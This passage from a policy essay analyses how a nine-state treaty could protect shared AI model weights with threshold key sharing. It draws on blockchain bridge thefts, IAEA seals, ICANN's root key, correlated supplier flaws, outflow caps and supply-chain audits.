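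The programs were individually good. Six never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one case in a thousand. But there were 1,255 cases on which at least two programs failed, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. Some students had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same awkward cases.

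The factor of ten comes from one experiment with student programmers, which measured wrong answers rather than security flaws. It is still good evidence against multiplying two suppliers' risks together as if they were independent. The students worked separately, as rival governments would, but the difficulty of the task was enough to correlate their errors.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can look for shared causes directly. Ahmadvand and colleagues include a question about this in their bridge assessment. They ask whether the verifiers share an organisation, an infrastructure account, an upstream provider or the software that reads the other blockchain. The worst of these four determines the score:

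| Score | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| 5 | Verifiers differ in all four respects |
| 3 | A majority are independent even in the worst respect |
| 2 | A majority share something in one respect, or there is only one verifier |
| 1 | A majority share something in two or more respects |

Different blockchain addresses don't count as evidence of independence. Verifiers score 2 if the auditor can't establish their identity, so an operator gains little by hiding the connections.

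The nine-state scheme would score 2, because six of the nine states use the same maker. If the treaty office also hired one firm to install every device, the score would fall to 1.

The scoring considers each kind of link separately, so it can miss the effect of combining them. Suppose the maker supplied only two of the allies and both unaligned states. Four states would share a maker and four would share an alliance. Neither group is a majority, so the scheme would score 3, even though the allies could still reach five shares through the maker. An auditor therefore also has to work out the effective threshold, counting every kind of link together. With nine states and a few dozen known links, a computer can quickly try every combination of two or three links.

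Finding links between shareholders is the harder problem. Ahmadvand and colleagues checked whether blockchain data from before each theft would have revealed the weakness behind the 29 set-up failures in their catalogue. It would have in 21 cases, which accounted for $1.34 billion of the $1.59 billion lost. In the other eight, the weakness lay outside the blockchain. Five bridges ran software that accepted false events, two had one operator keeping the signing keys in one place, and one had a hijacked website.

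The 21 successes don't show that the warning signs would predict new thefts, because Ahmadvand and colleagues built the signs from the same thefts, as they acknowledge. Multichain is not among the eight, presumably because the chain showed a single address that could release its funds, as it would have for a properly run group of independent signers.

There is no public ledger for AI weights. Every fact an auditor would need about the nine states is like the facts in the eight cases that blockchain data missed, so the treaty would have to rely on declarations and visits, even though an auditor's files might leak.

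### Seals, cameras and the internet's root key

Some institutions already have rules of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can't watch a storage site all year, so they leave seals and cameras there. Where measuring the material again would be difficult, the agency can cover each way out with two devices, such as a seal and a camera, that work independently and can't fail or be tampered with in the same way. Someone who learns to copy the seal still has to get past the camera.

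This requirement covers how the devices work, but two devices that work differently can still have the same origin. An article published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, criticises the IAEA's long tradition of adopting domestic safeguards technology, usually American, with little or no modification, and cites two of the agency's seals as examples. An adversary of the United States might reasonably also want a rule about who makes the devices.

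For AI weights, an equivalent pair might be a secure enclave and a separate device that limits how much data leaves the building. A flaw in the enclave would not weaken the limit, as long as the two devices share no supplier.

The internet's root key resembles the nine-state scheme more closely, because its custodians come from many countries. The Domain Name System translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Digital signatures protect the translations from forgery, and the root key is at the top of the chain of signatures. ICANN, the American non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps the key in HSMs at two sites. Each site has seven volunteer custodians, and at least three must take part for the HSM to sign. Seven other volunteers hold shares that protect the backup, and restoring it requires five of those shares.

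Both sites are in the United States, one in Virginia and one in California, so counting the custodians' nationalities would make this scheme look safer than it is. The custodians' access cards stay in safes at the sites, and each custodian carries only a key to the box that contains the card. A government that took over one building could drill the boxes open. The custodians are volunteers whose role is to make it hard for ICANN's staff to secretly misuse the key the scheme protects, not to keep that key from the US government.

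Several custodians have also given up their independence for convenience. In April 2020, when the pandemic stopped them from travelling, they sent their keys to ICANN's staff, who did the signing while the custodians watched online. Like Axie DAO, they let a trusted partner act for them, but everyone involved knew about it.

ICANN scheduled the switch to a new root key for 11 October 2026, more than two years after generating it. An earlier attempt stalled when the maker of ICANN's HSMs decided to stop producing them, so ICANN had to buy different devices and start again. In this case, relying on one maker led to a delay rather than a theft. The previous change, in 2018, happened a year late because too many network operators seemed unready. Chainflip's key was replaced every three days, but a key that the whole internet relies on can't be replaced that often.

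These weaknesses matter less for the root key partly because misuse is hard to hide. A forged signature works only if somebody sees it, and ICANN broadcasts its signing ceremonies. But a state that secretly decrypted a copy of the weights could use them without anyone else seeing.

### Limits on damage

Custodians can also assume that a theft will succeed and limit what it takes. Ahmadvand and colleagues put a ceiling on a bridge's loss:

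loss ≤ the smaller of V and C + rT,

where V is the amount at risk, C is the amount that may leave at once, r is the rate at which that allowance refills, and T is the time until somebody stops the bridge. They replayed the catalogued thefts in a computer model with an allowance of $1 million, refilling at $1 million a day, and a stop after one hour. These two measures alone reduced total losses from $3.52 billion to $123 million. Adding the rest of their recommended controls reduced them to $33 million, a 105-fold cut. With an allowance of $5 million and a stop after a day, the cut was only 18-fold. All of these figures assume that the attacker can't lift the limit.

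The same formula applies to weights, with bytes instead of dollars. Suppose 10 kilobytes per second may leave the data centre and somebody notices a theft after a week. The thief has about 6 gigabytes, or 0.2% of a 2.8-terabyte file. In this respect the limit protects weights better than funds, because 0.2% of a model is nearly worthless, while a thief can spend 0.2% of a bridge's money.

But T is the weak point, because a slow leak might go unnoticed, and after a year the thief would have 11% of the file. The states could therefore count all the data that has ever left and retire the model before the total reaches a tenth of the file. At the full 10 kilobytes per second, the total would reach that limit in about 11 months, but a verifier that sends out only short verdicts would last much longer. Porechna describes authorisation schemes that could enforce a limit on a running total without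 revealing the total to any one party, or require more approvals for riskier actions. For example, an inspection might need approval from five states, and moving the file might need eight.

Delays are harder to apply to key shares than to bridges. In four of the seven bridge thefts with known timing, attackers emptied the bridge within an hour of changing its settings, and in one case within 24 seconds. A 48-hour delay gives defenders time to cancel such changes, because the bridge's contract doesn't carry them out until the delay ends. Key shares have no built-in delay, so five states that have their shares and a copy of the encrypted file can open it as soon as they combine the shares.

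Simmons' "prepositioned" schemes offer a way around this. He wanted missile officers to hold shares that were useless, even if all were pooled, until a commander sent one more piece. A treaty office could hold that piece and release it 48 hours after announcing a request to all nine states. If the office had an independent 5% risk of compromise, an outsider's chance of theft would fall from 1.003% to about 0.05%. But the office could also hold up every request. If it were unavailable 5% of the time, the chance that a request fails would rise from 2.8% to 7.7%. And if it kept its piece in a device from the common maker, the same flaw would expose that piece too, and the outsider's chance would return to about 1%.

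An emergency stop helps least, because it can halt the machine that runs the model but can't recall a copy that has already left. Ahmadvand and colleagues recommend keeping the keys that stop a bridge separate from those that move its money, so that a thief who steals one kind doesn't control both. If every state could stop the verifier, each would have a veto again. A stop that expired after a week unless five states renewed it would allow time to investigate without letting one state end inspections permanently. Ahmadvand and colleagues give lower ratings to bridges whose pauses have no end date, because freezing funds indefinitely also harms their owners.

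| Limit | On a bridge | On weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on outflow | Caps the loss if somebody notices in time | Works while the file stays in one place, and needs a lifetime total |
| Delay | The contract enforces it | Needs an extra holder, such as a treaty office |
| Emergency stop | Saves whatever has not left | Stops further use but recovers nothing |

### Does diversity bring in weaker suppliers?

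The usual remedy for relying on one maker is to use several, but the market leader may lead because its products are better. Suppose the allies and unaligned states split evenly between two makers, so that each maker supplies three states and the rival bloc's own factory supplies another three. An attacker then needs flaws in two designs, or a flaw in one and break-ins at two other states. The table compares this with the original arrangement, where the risk was 1.003%. The last column assumes that two designs fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

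| Chance that each design has a disastrous flaw | Theft, if flaws are independent | Theft, if joint flaws are ten times as common |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13% | 0.38% |
| 2% | 0.31% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 0.55% | 2.8% |

If flaws are independent, the new suppliers can be about four and a half times as risky as the original maker before the change does harm. If joint flaws are ten times as common as independence would predict, switching to suppliers even twice as risky does harm. Diversity therefore helps when suppliers are of similar quality, but a treaty that forced states to use an obscure maker just to be different could make the scheme worse.

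Porechna similarly notes that when members use different signature methods, the security guarantee for a joint approval is only as strong as the weakest method. That is right as a guarantee, but it overstates the damage from breaking one method. An attacker who can forge one state's signature still needs four more approvals, whereas an attacker who breaks a method that all nine states share could forge every approval.

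### How independence decays

Even a thorough audit describes a system only as it was on the day of the audit. Ahmadvand and colleagues repeated 135 assessments on nine live bridge connections after about three weeks, and two needed a new investigation because the bridge had changed. At that rate, about a quarter of the findings would be out of date within a year, though the sample is small and a change may be an improvement.

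They deal with this by listing, for many of their questions, the event that should trigger a new assessment, such as a replaced signer or a lower threshold. The treaty could likewise require a new assessment after certain events, which states would have to report: a new supplier, a merger between two suppliers, a software update, a shared contractor, or any permission for one state to act for another. The delegation to Sky Mavis would have been on that list. Shareholders cannot see some changes, such as two makers starting to buy the same chip, so the makers would have to report too.

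### States that will not open their equipment

Governments rarely let rivals inspect the devices that guard their secrets, and one good reason is that inspection equipment can reveal more than its owners agreed to. *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (ScienceBlogs, 2018) recounts how Simmons found a serious weakness in cryptographic technology meant for checking the SALT II agreement on nuclear missiles. The weakness became known as a subliminal channel, a way to hide extra information in messages that appear to contain only what both sides approved. States worried about hidden channels in a rival's equipment can cite this precedent, although the article says Simmons' published paper doesn't describe the original weakness in detail.

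States can check some things without opening a device in use. Each could buy ten devices, let its rivals pick nine to take apart, and keep the tenth. If the seller had tampered with one of the ten, the state would have a 10% chance of keeping that one. The inspection would probably catch an implant like the one in the Ledger wallets if the seller had put it in several devices. It would not catch a weakness in the design, like Crypto AG's, since all ten devices would be identical and match their maker's design.

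To check for shared design weaknesses, the states need to know which parts their devices have in common. Each state could list the chips, code libraries and suppliers behind its devices. The states could then compare the lists by joint computation, which would reveal only whether any five of them share a part. This method is far too slow for running a large model, but it can easily compare a few thousand entries.

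A state could lie about its list, though most have little reason to, because an undetected shared flaw would expose their own share as well. But a state that planted the flaw would want the others to keep buying the product, and it could leave the affected part off its own list or arrange for the maker to leave it off everyone's. Crypto AG's customers could all have answered truthfully, and comparing their lists would have shown that they used the same company. They would still have had to decide that this mattered more than the quality of its machines.
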